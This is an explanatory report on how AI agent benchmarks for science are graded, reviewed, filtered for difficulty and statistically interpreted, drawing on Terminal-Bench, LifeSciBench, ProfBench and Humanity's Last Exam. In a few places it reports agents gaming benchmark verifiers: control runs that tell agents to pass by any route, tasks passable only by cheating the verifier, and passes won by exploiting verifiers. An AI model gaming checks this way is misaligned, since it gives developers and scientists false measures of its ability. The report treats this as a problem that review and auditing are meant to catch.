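The choice of marking rule can change which of two agents ranks higher, even when their work stays the same. Under all-or-nothing marking, agent A beats agent B by 50% to 25%. With partial credit, B wins by 80% to 60%. B also wins with a 70% pass mark, but A would win if the mark were raised to 85%.

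Which agent is better depends on whether incomplete work is still useful. A literature summary that covers 80% of the important points is a decent draft that a scientist can complete, but one error can ruin a plan for assembling DNA. In LifeSciBench's cloning task, the pieces of DNA have short single-stranded ends, called overhangs, and two pieces join only if their overhangs match. A response with one wrong overhang in a primer may lose as few as 6 of the rubric's 100 points, so it could score 94% and pass comfortably even though the construct it describes wouldn't assemble.

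An author could prevent this by making some criteria compulsory, so that a response with a wrong overhang fails however many other points it earns. Compulsory criteria need careful checking, because a single wrong one would fail every good response. They work best when a program can confirm the result, such as whether overhangs match.

Partial credit is still useful to developers because, if every model scores zero under all-or-nothing marking, they can't tell whether the latest one has improved. A scientist choosing an agent would learn most from a report that gives both scores and identifies which mistakes caused the agent to fail a task.

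### Model judges and experts

Marking by hand is expensive at scale. LifeSciBench has 19,020 criteria, so marking one attempt by each of five models takes 95,100 decisions. At one minute per decision, an expert would need 1,585 hours, which would cost about $160,000 at $100 an hour. Model judges make rubrics of this size affordable, if they agree with experts often enough.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges' grades with experts' grades. The benchmark, from the chip company Nvidia, has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Experts wrote 15 to 60 criteria for most tasks, then marked whether responses from three models (OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1) met each criterion. Each model judge made the same yes-or-no decision, seeing one response and one criterion at a time but not the original task.

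A model judge can grade work that it couldn't have done itself, because the expert has already done the difficult part and written the result into the criterion. For example, the judge doesn't need to analyse the tumour data to check whether a response states an odds ratio between 11 and 13. But because it relies on the expert's criteria, the judge is unlikely to recognise a good answer that the expert didn't foresee.

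Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising the criteria a response met and those it didn't. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.2. When two more experts re-marked part of the data, the experts' agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

The two scales differ, but they can be roughly converted by assuming that yes and no were equally common and that judges erred equally often in both directions. On those assumptions, the experts would have agreed with one another about 96% of the time, and the best judge would have agreed with them about 79% of the time. A judge that is wrong on about one criterion in five cannot replace an expert on any particular criterion.

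Better judge models may not close the whole gap. In physics, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 90.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 76.2. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 68.2 and Llama scored 69.3. If the chemistry criteria were merely difficult, GPT-5 should have outscored Llama there too. More likely, some criteria were ambiguous, or the chemists relied on knowledge they hadn't written down. A clearer rubric would then help more than a stronger judge. These judges are over a year old, and current ones may do better, particularly in fields where GPT-5 already outscored Llama.

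A judge's average scores are much more accurate than its single decisions. The overall scores that Wang and colleagues' eventual choice of judge gave the three models differed from the experts' scores by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. The differences are this small because undeserved points and wrongly withheld ones largely cancel out over thousands of decisions.

A judge's mistakes don't fully cancel out within a single task. On a rubric with 25 equal criteria, a response that meets 18 scores 72% and passes, while one that meets 17 scores 68% and fails. If a judge made independent mistakes on a fifth of the criteria, chance alone would typically shift the number it marks as met by about two, or eight percentage points. Pass rates therefore depend more on the judge's accuracy than average scores do, because many responses may be close to the pass mark.

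### Favouritism

Random mistakes are less worrying than a judge that consistently prefers one model's answers. Researchers have long suspected that models favour their own style of writing. Wang and colleagues tested for this by subtracting the experts' average mark for each model from the judge's average mark. A positive figure in this table means that the judge was too generous, in percentage points:

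| Judge | Answers by o3 | Answers by DeepSeek R1 | Answers by Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| o3, low reasoning effort | +3.8 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 |

GPT-4.1 graded every model too leniently, which inflates the scores but hardly affects the ranking. GPT-4.1-nano graded o3 too strictly and Grok 4 almost accurately, so it could easily have ranked a better model below a worse one. Wang and colleagues therefore evaluate judges partly by the difference between the highest and lowest figures in each judge's row, which is 0.9 points for GPT-4.1 and 13.8 for GPT-4.1-nano.

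The evidence for self-preference is mixed. The judge o3 favoured its own answers by one to two points, but Grok 4 was more lenient towards DeepSeek's answers than its own, and GPT-4.1-nano graded a model from its own company most harshly. Wang and colleagues also found that more reasoning generally made judges agree more closely with the experts, but also made them more lenient towards o3.

On LifeSciBench, GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.4 points in normalised score, so a grading bias of two points could reverse second and third place. GPT-Rosalind's lead of 5.7 points is less likely to come from bias, though a judge as uneven as GPT-4.1-nano could have produced it. Bias matters here because OpenAI ran the test and made three of the five models.

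Liu and colleagues had independent experts re-mark a sample of responses and compared their marks with the automated ones. The paper lists the right measures, including the average error and how often the two agreed on a pass, but it reports none of the results and doesn't name the model that did the marking. Readers can't work out how much of the difference between two models' scores comes from the automated marking, though the ranking may well be right.

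Long answers are another possible source of bias, because a response that covers more has more chances to meet a criterion. The effect in *ProfBench* was small. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write longer answers, the answers grew by 32.4% and the score rose by 1.1 points. When they set it to write shorter ones, length fell by 30.7% and the score by 3.0 points. Scientists may value brevity more than the scoring reflects, so a benchmark could reasonably limit the length of responses or deduct points for irrelevant material.

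### Better judging and what it costs

The cheapest way to improve grading is to choose the judge carefully. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b graded physics, chemistry and style best when it reasoned at length, and graded other areas better when it reasoned briefly. With its reasoning adjusted this way, it matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on their combined measure of agreement and fairness. Grading the public half of the data cost $0.70, compared with $41.46 for Gemini. At those rates, and with responses of similar length, the 95,100 decisions for LifeSciBench would cost roughly $20 with gpt-oss-120b or $1,100 with Gemini, both less than 1% of the cost of grading by hand.

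Producing the responses can cost much more than marking them. In the same study, 16 responses from o3 to each of 40 tasks cost $48. Some tasks gave almost the same score every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on one chemistry task ranged from 11.2 to 63.8. Wang and colleagues repeated the unstable tasks more often than the stable ones, which cut the average to four responses per task and the cost to $12 without making the overall result less reliable.

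Clearer criteria also help, but they take experts' time. Each *ProfBench* task took its writer about 10 to 20 hours, including writing the criteria and marking three responses. For 80 tasks, that is about 800 to 1,600 hours, not counting the reviewers' time. The reviewers thought that 41.4% of the criteria needed improvement at some stage, so a benchmark built from first drafts is likely to have many weak criteria.

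A third option is to use two model judges from different companies and send their disagreements to people. Dong and colleagues did this when they audited failed attempts. Their two judges disagreed on 74 of 150 cases, either about whether the agent had really failed or about why. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74, together with 30 cases on which the judges agreed, since two judges can make the same mistake. People therefore reviewed more than two-thirds of the cases. They would review a smaller share if the criteria were simple yes-or-no ones, because the judges would have fewer ways to disagree.

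Steunebrink recommends a pilot in which people check the judge before it marks the whole benchmark. The pilot's size depends on how precise the estimate of agreement needs to be. If the judge and an expert agree on about 80% of passes and failures, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 responses. At 25 criteria per response and one minute per criterion, the expert's work would take just over 100 hours and cost about $10,000, roughly a fifteenth of the cost of marking all five models by hand. Publishing the result would help readers decide which differences on the leaderboard are large enough to trust.

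## Reviewing tasks and setting their difficulty

Once a task has a working grader, someone other than its author has to look for mistakes. The reference solution may contain an error, or the instruction may be ambiguous. Reviewers also have to judge whether the task is hard enough to include. Agents fail faulty tasks as well as hard ones, so reviewers can't tell from the score alone which kind a task is.

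### From 920 proposals to 70 tasks

Suppose the astronomer proposes the spectral-line task to Terminal-Bench-Science. The proposal gets an automatic review and a public discussion. If reviewers approve it, the astronomer builds the task and submits it for more automated checks.

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) describes the control runs for Terminal-Bench 3, the team's general benchmark. The team ran the reference solution and an empty submission, and also told some agents to pass by any available route, to find out whether they could get around the verifier.

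Next, a domain reviewer and a technical reviewer examine the task in parallel. The domain reviewer judges whether the science is valid and realistic, and might ask whether an astronomer would use a calibration file from another session. The technical reviewer inspects the container and the verifier, and might notice that the tolerance is wide enough to accept an uncorrected width. Reviewers also confirm that leading agents don't easily solve the task. A "bar raiser" then makes a final quality check.

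Terminal-Bench gives these counts for the first release:

| Stage | Tasks | Share of previous stage | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 920 | | 100% |
| Approved | 464 | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Built and submitted | 386 | 83.2% | 42.0% |
| Accepted | 70 | 18.1% | 7.6% |

The steepest drop comes after the scientist has done most of the work. However, 18.1% is not quite an acceptance rate, because the team went straight on to version 0.2 and some of the other 316 tasks may only have needed more time.

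Terminal-Bench 3 has a fuller record of why tasks fail review. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used a language model to sort 555 unsuccessful submissions by the main reason for rejection. The most common reason was that the task was too easy, but agents did badly on many of the others:

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate in ordinary trials |
|---|---|
| Too easy | 64% |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 45% |
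| Verifier open to cheating | 41% |
| Broken or unpredictable setup | 18% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 17% |
| Verifier too narrow, or task too hard | 10% |

The reviewers deserve some credit for rejecting the tasks in the bottom half of this table, because a team that wanted only low scores could have kept most of them.

LifeSciBench relied more on repeated expert review. Liu and colleagues report that accepted tasks went through an average of six automated review cycles and at least two rounds of expert review, with no limit on revisions. Reviewers compared the rubric with the question and checked that the task required real scientific judgement and that the facts were right. Each task needed either a verifiable answer or agreement from at least 90% of the domain experts. If fewer than ten experts judged a task without a verifiable answer, one dissenter could block it.

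Of the 453 scientists who later validated the benchmark, 98.3% agreed that the tasks were realistic and 96.5% that they rested on appropriate evidence. These ratings are good evidence of realism but weaker evidence that the rubrics are correct, because a biologist can recognise a realistic cloning problem without checking every letter of the expected DNA sequence. A second review of the rubrics should start with the 171 tasks, out of 750, that no model passed.

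### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam tested questions on AI models before expert review, so reviewers saw only those the models had failed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that each question received one to three reviews in the first round, mainly to help the contributor improve it. Organisers and reviewers then chose the final questions from about 6,000 candidates. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

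In July 2025 FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the answers with published research, and found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. The misleading answers are not necessarily wrong, since an answer can be misleading when the literature is divided.

The organisers ran their own check and got 18%, which they added to a revised version of their preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Even this lower figure is large compared with the gaps between leading models. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, and the organisers launched HLE-Rolling, a version they update in response to complaints, according to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

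In *HLE-Verified*, a team at Alibaba (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts assessed each question and answer, and leading models made eight attempts at it. In-house experts then weighed the evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Where a question seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, which led to 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or the question needed a specialist the team didn't have.

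More than 668 questions were usable, since some revisions only fixed bad formatting or flawed explanations of correct answers. The change in scores is a better guide to how many questions were faulty. After the revisions, eight models gained 7–10 percentage points on average across the exam and 30–40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If their scores on the other questions hardly changed, about a quarter of the questions had such an error. This estimate may be somewhat high, because models helped check the questions and the corrected answers could lean towards answers the models already gave.

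*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used software to audit tasks from 168 benchmarks. The software flagged major problems in 137 of the 500 questions it examined from Humanity's Last Exam (27%), but in only 5 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond (2.5%). It flagged a larger share of tasks in some newer science benchmarks, including 91 of 200 (45.5%) in AstroVisBench, an astronomy test.

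Part of the contrast between the two exams may be an artefact, because an AI auditor will question the answer key more often on an exam that models find hard. But the exams also used different selection criteria. With few exceptions, GPQA Diamond includes only questions that two other experts had answered correctly, while Humanity's Last Exam selected for questions that models got wrong.

### Why difficulty filtering concentrates errors

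Imagine 1,000 candidate tasks, of which 900 are sound and 100 have wrong answer keys. The benchmark's makers run the best available models and drop every task that the models solve. A model that does a faulty task correctly still fails it, so all 100 faulty tasks stay in. The number of sound tasks that stay depends on how good the models are:

| Sound tasks that models solve | Sound tasks left | Faulty tasks left | Faulty share of what is left |
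|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 720 | 100 | 12% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

In general, if a fraction e of the candidates is faulty and models solve a fraction s of the sound ones, then

faulty share = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

The task writers in this example are equally careful in every row, but the faulty share of the benchmark grows as the models improve, so review has to improve too. To keep that share at 5%, the benchmark's makers could accept an error rate of at most about 4% among the candidate tasks when models solve 20% of the sound ones, about 1% when models solve 80%, and about 0.3% when models solve 95%.

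The formula also shows how Humanity's Last Exam could contain so many errors without its contributors having been especially careless. They made over 70,000 attempts to write questions the models couldn't answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. That roughly matches the 80% row, although many attempts may have been versions of the same question. If later review removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, an error rate of 4–8% among the original questions would be enough to produce the 18–29% that the two checks found.

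Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how selecting images that models misclassify changes the share of wrong labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, and by one of the relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among images that one older model misclassifies and 61% among those that all 66 models in the main comparison misclassify. Only 11% of that last group are the clear but difficult pictures that a benchmark maker would want, with a correct label and only one labelled object.

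These percentages won't carry over to science, because photographs are very different from research workflows. The effect should still go in the same direction, because that depends only on models failing faulty items more often than sound ones.

Some evidence suggests that careful human selection afterwards can remove the label errors that this kind of filtering concentrates. ImageNet-A consists of clear pictures of single objects that people picked from images a model had misclassified. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. The human selection probably helped, but ImageNet-A's filter also concentrated errors less than most such filters, because the model's predictions were restricted to 200 of the 1,000 possible labels.

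Filtering first and reviewing afterwards also saves work. In the 80% row, reviewers would have 280 tasks to examine instead of 1,000. If they caught 80 of the 100 faulty ones, 20 would remain among 200 tasks, or 10%. Reviewing all 1,000 tasks first, and catching faulty ones at the same rate, would lead to the same result but require more than three times as many reviews. Humanity's Last Exam therefore used a reasonable order, but its reviewers needed much more time for each question than they had.

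### Audits of agent benchmarks

Agent tasks can go wrong in more ways than exam questions can, since the container and the verifier may be faulty even when the science is right. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined 125 tasks from the Terminal-Bench 3 record that no agent had passed honestly:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reference solution works and the audit found no major fault | 78 |
| Too little evidence that anyone can solve the task | 21 |
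| Reference solution fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents can pass only by cheating the verifier | 4 |

Of the 125 tasks, 26 (21%) had an identifiable fault, and another 21 were dropped but might be sound. Some of the 78 that survived may still be faulty, because 53 of them have only one recorded successful run of the reference solution.

An earlier version, Terminal-Bench 2.0, went through human review, checks by language models and attempts to cheat its verifiers before release. Even so, *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports problems in 28 of its 89 tasks. In one, the verifier required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, but this requirement wasn't in the instruction. Some of the other problems arose only after release, when outside software changed.

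Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, 7 medium and 2 easy. The repairs raised some agents' scores by more than 10 percentage points, but the two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before. Buchanan and colleagues explain that making a hard task solvable helps only the agents that are good enough to solve it. Faults in hard tasks can therefore hide differences between strong and weak agents.

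*Veritas* (2026) audited the verifiers for 82 public tasks from Agents' Last Exam. One AI agent read each verifier's code and wrote answers designed to expose mistakes in it, and a second agent tried to refute the findings. A fault counted only if running the verifier confirmed it. In 27 tasks (33%), the verifier accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Some of these faults may never affect a real agent, because the auditor was looking for unusual answers. Still, a third is a high proportion for a benchmark that companies cite when they launch models.

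### Which models and which work the filter hides

Filtering tasks by difficulty would distort scores even if every task were sound. Suppose two equally good agents, A and B, each solve 500 of 1,000 tasks, including 350 that both solve. If the benchmark's makers drop every task that A solves, 500 remain. B solves 150 of these, or 30%, while A scores zero if it performs as before. A new agent that is no better than A could therefore appear much better.

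In practice A would score a little above zero, because agents don't give the same answer every time. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* makes this point about the first results of Humanity's Last Exam. It attributes the low scores partly to the filtering and warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The reviewers of Terminal-Bench-Science calibrated the difficulty of its first release against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably lowered those two models' scores the most. Opus 5 still came first with 30.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 22.4%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 21.4%. Their lead over Fable 5 might well be larger on tasks not calibrated against them, although Fable 5 comes from the same company as Opus 5 and may share some of its weaknesses.

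Terminal-Bench also reports that every model tested on both benchmarks scored more than 10 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench-Science than on Terminal-Bench 3.0, and that this gap was deliberate. The gap therefore does not show that agents are worse at science than at general computer work.

A benchmark filtered for difficulty also doesn't represent a scientist's ordinary work. Agents passed 64% of trials on the submissions that Terminal-Bench 3 rejected as too easy, and a scientist whose work resembled those tasks would find an agent far more useful than they would expect from the leaderboard. Benchmark makers could correct this impression cheaply by publishing agents' results on tasks that reviewers considered sound but too easy, since they have often already paid for those trials.

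The usual defence of filtering is that easy tasks can't separate the leading systems. Suppose one agent solves 60 of 100 hard tasks and another solves 40. If the makers add 900 tasks that both agents solve, the scores become 96% and 94%. The gap is still 20 tasks, but it now looks trivial, and the testers have to pay for 900 more trials per agent. Developers also learn little from tasks their models already do well.

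The best tasks for ranking current agents are those that some agents pass and others fail. Easy tasks can be dropped because they don't separate the agents, but tasks that every agent fails have the same problem. Those tasks may become useful once better agents arrive, but for now they are the most likely to be faulty.

Besides pass rates, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues looked at how many tokens (the small units of text that models produce) the shortest successful attempt at each task used. The figure was typically about 24,800 for tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,400 for tasks they passed often. The measure is rough, since some models are wordier than others. But it applies only to tasks that an agent has solved, so a task with an impossible answer key can't count as hard.

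### How to find a faulty task

The most convincing check, which METR asks for, is to have a second expert solve the task with only what the agent gets. If two experts each get 10% of tasks wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1% of tasks, and an error will go unnoticed only if they make the same mistake. The second expert should come from a different laboratory, because colleagues often share unwritten conventions that let them fill in what an ambiguous instruction leaves out.

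If a task's author and a second expert get different results, either may be wrong, or the instruction may allow both answers. A third expert can usually tell which, if the first two kept a record of their work. Other experts found the minor problems in APEX-Agents by solving tasks independently, but Terminal-Bench-Science's announcement doesn't mention this step.

Having a second expert solve every task would be expensive. At $100 an hour and eight hours per task, it would cost $56,000 for the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with the about $41,000 that the team spent on testing nine models. Some tasks would take much longer than eight hours. A team with less money could start with the tasks that no agent has passed, where an independent expert's correct solution would be most valuable.

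Reading failed attempts takes less work. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues describe two Terminal-Bench 3 tasks with a pass rate of zero. In one, all 18 attempts broke down for technical reasons before the agent had done any real work, so the result provides no evidence about the agents' ability. The other task is much more likely to be hard, because agents made 33 attempts and typically produced about 275,000 tokens before failing, while the reference solution passed.

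A reader should also look for agents that independently reach the same "wrong" answer. Such agreement is a reason to recheck the answer key, but not to change it without an expert's judgement. Zhai and colleagues found that errors in the questions and answers of Humanity's Last Exam were strongly associated with models' confidence. But agents can also agree on an answer that really is wrong. In Gamow's DNA library task, all five agents chose the same preparation, but the laboratory chose a different one, and the measurements supported its choice.

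Reviewers who read only failed attempts at unsolved tasks will miss some faults. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 142 tasks with one type of fault in a programming collection. Agents had never solved 57 of them but had solved the other 85 at least once, so an audit of unsolved tasks alone would have missed 60% of the faulty ones. Reviewers should therefore also read some attempts at solved tasks, including successful attempts, in case an agent passed by exploiting the verifier.

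Software can help reviewers decide where to look. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) proposes automated audits before release to find problems such as faulty logic in a reference solution or a badly chosen tolerance. Buchanan and colleagues compared their own AI auditor's findings with the repairs that the maintainers made to Terminal-Bench 2.0. The auditor flagged about 20 of the 28 repaired tasks (71%). It also flagged about 15 others, so about 57% of the tasks it flagged were repaired. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because its findings had helped the maintainers decide what to repair.

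## Running agents, reading the scores and renewing the tasks

At the release of Terminal-Bench-Science in August 2026, each of nine models attempted all 70 tasks three times, which makes 210 trials per model. Snorkel AI now lists 17 models. This table shows nine of them, with the number of passed trials worked out from the percentages:

| Model and harness | Model released | Trials passed | Resolution rate | Total cost | Cost per passed trial |
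|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 3 September | 143 | 68.1% | $4,997 | $35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 22 September | 133 | 63.3% | $4,874 | $37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 1 September | 84 | 40.0% | $6,250 | $74 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 24 July | 63 | 30.0% | $6,990 | $111 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 9 July | 47 | 22.4% | $4,220 | $90 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 9 June | 45 | 21.4% | $14,180 | $315 |
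| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 10 September | 33 | 15.7% | $386 | $12 |
| Grok 4.7, Grok Build | 21 September | 30 | 14.3% | $3,071 | $102 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 2 September | 26 | 12.4% | $1,120 | $43 |

Models released within weeks of the benchmark more than doubled the best score, and the cost per passed trial fell by about two-thirds. DeepSeek's passes cost even less, but it passed far fewer trials, presumably on the easier tasks, so a scientist couldn't count on getting the harder results at that price.

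The scores rose in every domain, most of all in mathematics:

| Domain | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 29.8% | 54.4% | 59.6% |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 27.5% | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 45.8% | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 25.5% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Engineering sciences | 9 | 29.6% | 63.0% | 70.4% |

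Weaker models' scores vary more between fields. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 12 of 51 trials in the physical sciences and none of 51 in mathematics. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tied with Opus 5 in the physical sciences, at a cost of $119 compared with $1,850 for Opus 5, but passed fewer than half as many mathematics trials.

In early December 2026 the leaderboard still covered only version 0.1, although the deadline for submitting tasks to version 0.2 had passed on 5 October. It also had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the best current agent may well be able to score higher than 68.1%.

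### How much the scores could be off

Snorkel AI gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 68.1% ± 3.2. The page doesn't define the second number, but it matches one standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited number of similar trials would give. For n independent trials with a pass rate p, the formula is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.681 and n = 210, the standard error is 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side of the score, which would normally contain the true value about 95% of the time, runs from about 62% to 75%.

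The trials aren't independent, though, because three of them use the same task. If Astra can't classify a set of Greenland lakes by how they drained, it will probably fail that task all three times, and the second and third failures add little information. In the extreme case where trials on the same task always agree, the benchmark has only 70 separate results, and the standard error is √(0.681 × 0.319/70), or 5.6 points. The general formula for three trials per task is

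effective number of trials = 210/(1 + 2r),

where r is the correlation between trials on the same task. A correlation of 0.5 would leave 105 effective trials and a standard error of 4.5 points.

These larger errors matter for predicting how Astra would do on other tasks of this kind, which is what most readers want to know. For those interested only in these 70 tasks, agreement between trials means that running the test again would give nearly the same score. Even 5.6 points is an optimistic estimate of the error on other tasks, because the formula assumes that the makers drew the 70 tasks at random from scientific work, but they selected them for difficulty.

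Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is 4.8 points, or ten trials out of 210. If all trials were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.2² + 3.3²), or about 4.6 points, and two equally good agents would have about a 30% chance of differing by at least 4.8 points. If trials on the same task always agreed, the standard error would be about 8 points and that chance would be more than 50%. Under either assumption, the lead is not good evidence that Astra is better. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is 28 points, more than three standard errors even if trials on the same task always agree.

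A paired comparison uses the data better. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task that defeats both of them says nothing about which is stronger. Suppose that each agent's trials always agree, and that Astra solves 48 tasks and Opus 44. These totals could come from very different results:

| | Tasks only Astra solves | Tasks only Opus solves | Chance of so lopsided a split between equal agents |
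|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same tasks | 4 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Often different tasks | 14 | 10 | 54% |

The percentages treat each disagreement as a coin toss. The first case is not convincing, but it is much stronger evidence than the second, and an unpaired calculation gives the same result for both. Snorkel AI's page has only totals by domain. Astra leads in four of the five domains, by two to four trials each, and Opus leads in the physical sciences by one. This slightly favors Astra, but a proper comparison needs results for each task.

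Running more trials per task would do little to settle the question if an agent's results hardly change from one trial to the next. On the pessimistic assumption, and without pairing, a benchmark would need nearly 800 tasks for a lead of 4.8 points to reach two standard errors. Steunebrink lists missing statistical tests among the flaws that audits often find in agent benchmarks. For a benchmark of 70 expert-written tasks, a paired test is probably the most useful, because it requires nothing beyond publishing the results.

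### Passing once and passing every time

A scientist who gives an agent the same kind of analysis every week cares about more than its average. At 68%, the agent may pass most tasks reliably and always fail the rest, or it may pass every task about two times in three. These examples all have an average of 68%:

| How success is spread over tasks | Passes all three trials | Passes at least one |
|---|---|---|
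| Every task has a 68% chance | 31% | 97% |
| 50% of tasks always pass, 36% pass half the time, 14% never pass | 55% | 82% |
| 68% of tasks always pass, 32% never pass | 68% | 68% |

The first row comes from 0.68³ = 0.31 and 1 − 0.32³ = 0.97. If the attempts at each task are independent, no other spread of pass rates across tasks gives a lower expected share of tasks passed on all three attempts, so that expected share lies between 31% and 68%.

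The agent in the last row is easier to work with because its user can learn which jobs to give it and expect the same quality next time. The agent in the first row may fail tomorrow at something it did perfectly today, so a scientist impressed by one trial would trust it too much.

For some work the first agent is better, because it nearly always succeeds if it can try three times. Terminal-Bench-Science has three tasks in formal mathematics, one of which requires a proof in the language Lean. A proof checker can reject bad attempts at that task, so only one attempt has to succeed. An astronomer who gets three different widths for a spectral line has no such checker and may not know which to believe.

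Terminal-Bench already runs three trials per task, so it could report how many tasks each agent passed zero, one, two and three times. Three trials are too few to reliably estimate an agent's chance of passing a single task, since an agent with a 68% chance will still fail all three about 3% of the time. But three trials on each of 70 tasks would be enough to show which row of the table an agent is closest to.

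### The effect of the harness and the time limit

Hugging Face's guide to building agent tests cites an audit of Terminal-Bench. According to the guide's Korean summary, accuracy on version 2.1 fell by up to 29.9 points when testers kept the same OpenAI model but replaced Codex with Terminus-2, the Terminal-Bench team's own harness.

The audit, by Buchanan and colleagues, explains most of the drop. The gap was about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 30 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. When they let the agents work for up to 32 times the normal time limit, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. So Terminus-2 had mainly made the models slower, which caused them to fail tasks under the normal limit.

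*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) describes a harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 that wasted time by always waiting for a fixed period after typing a command, even if the command had finished at once. These pauses used up a quarter to a third of the time allowed, and about a fifth of the trials ended in a timeout. A revised harness checked the terminal and continued as soon as it was ready for the next command.

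Timeouts accounted for more than half of the failed trials that Buchanan and colleagues examined. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, although the harnesses ran different models. The verifier still checks whatever an agent has produced when it times out, and 11.8% of the timed-out trials passed. The analysis excluded trials that ended in technical breakdowns, about 27% of the original total. If testers counted them as failures, an agent that passes 60% of the remaining trials would score only 44%.

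Smaller effects can still change a ranking. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 has two models in two harnesses each:

| Model | In its maker's harness | In Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.5 is ahead by 0.3 points in the first column and behind by 2.2 in the second. The standard errors are about two points, so neither difference means much. On the older version 2.0, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that the same model's scores often differed between harnesses by well over the published standard errors. It also found large differences between models in the same harness, so a good harness doesn't make up for a weak model.

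The largest recent gap between reported scores is on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether agents can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%. The main reason for the difference is probably ARC Prize's adapted harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests.

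On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran in their makers' own harnesses, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 ran in Claude Code, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran in Codex. The last three may do better in harnesses designed for them. The leaderboard is therefore more useful to a scientist who plans to use a tested combination, such as Codex with Astra, than to someone who wants to know which company has the best model.

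The same model can have quite different scores on the same benchmark. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 at 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 12.6 points above its score on the public leaderboard. Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 was 29.0%, almost the same as the public 30.0%. OpenAI's figure for Astra, according to Tabbit, was 64.6%, below the public score.

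Safety filtering can't explain much of the Fable gap. The public version of Fable 5.1 sends some life-science requests to Opus 5, but on the public leaderboard it passed 38.6% of life-science trials, about the same as in the other domains. To reach 52.6% overall through life science alone, it would have had to pass about 26 of the 35 life-science trials it failed. Differences in time limits or harness settings seem more likely explanations, but Anthropic would have to publish its logs to settle the question.

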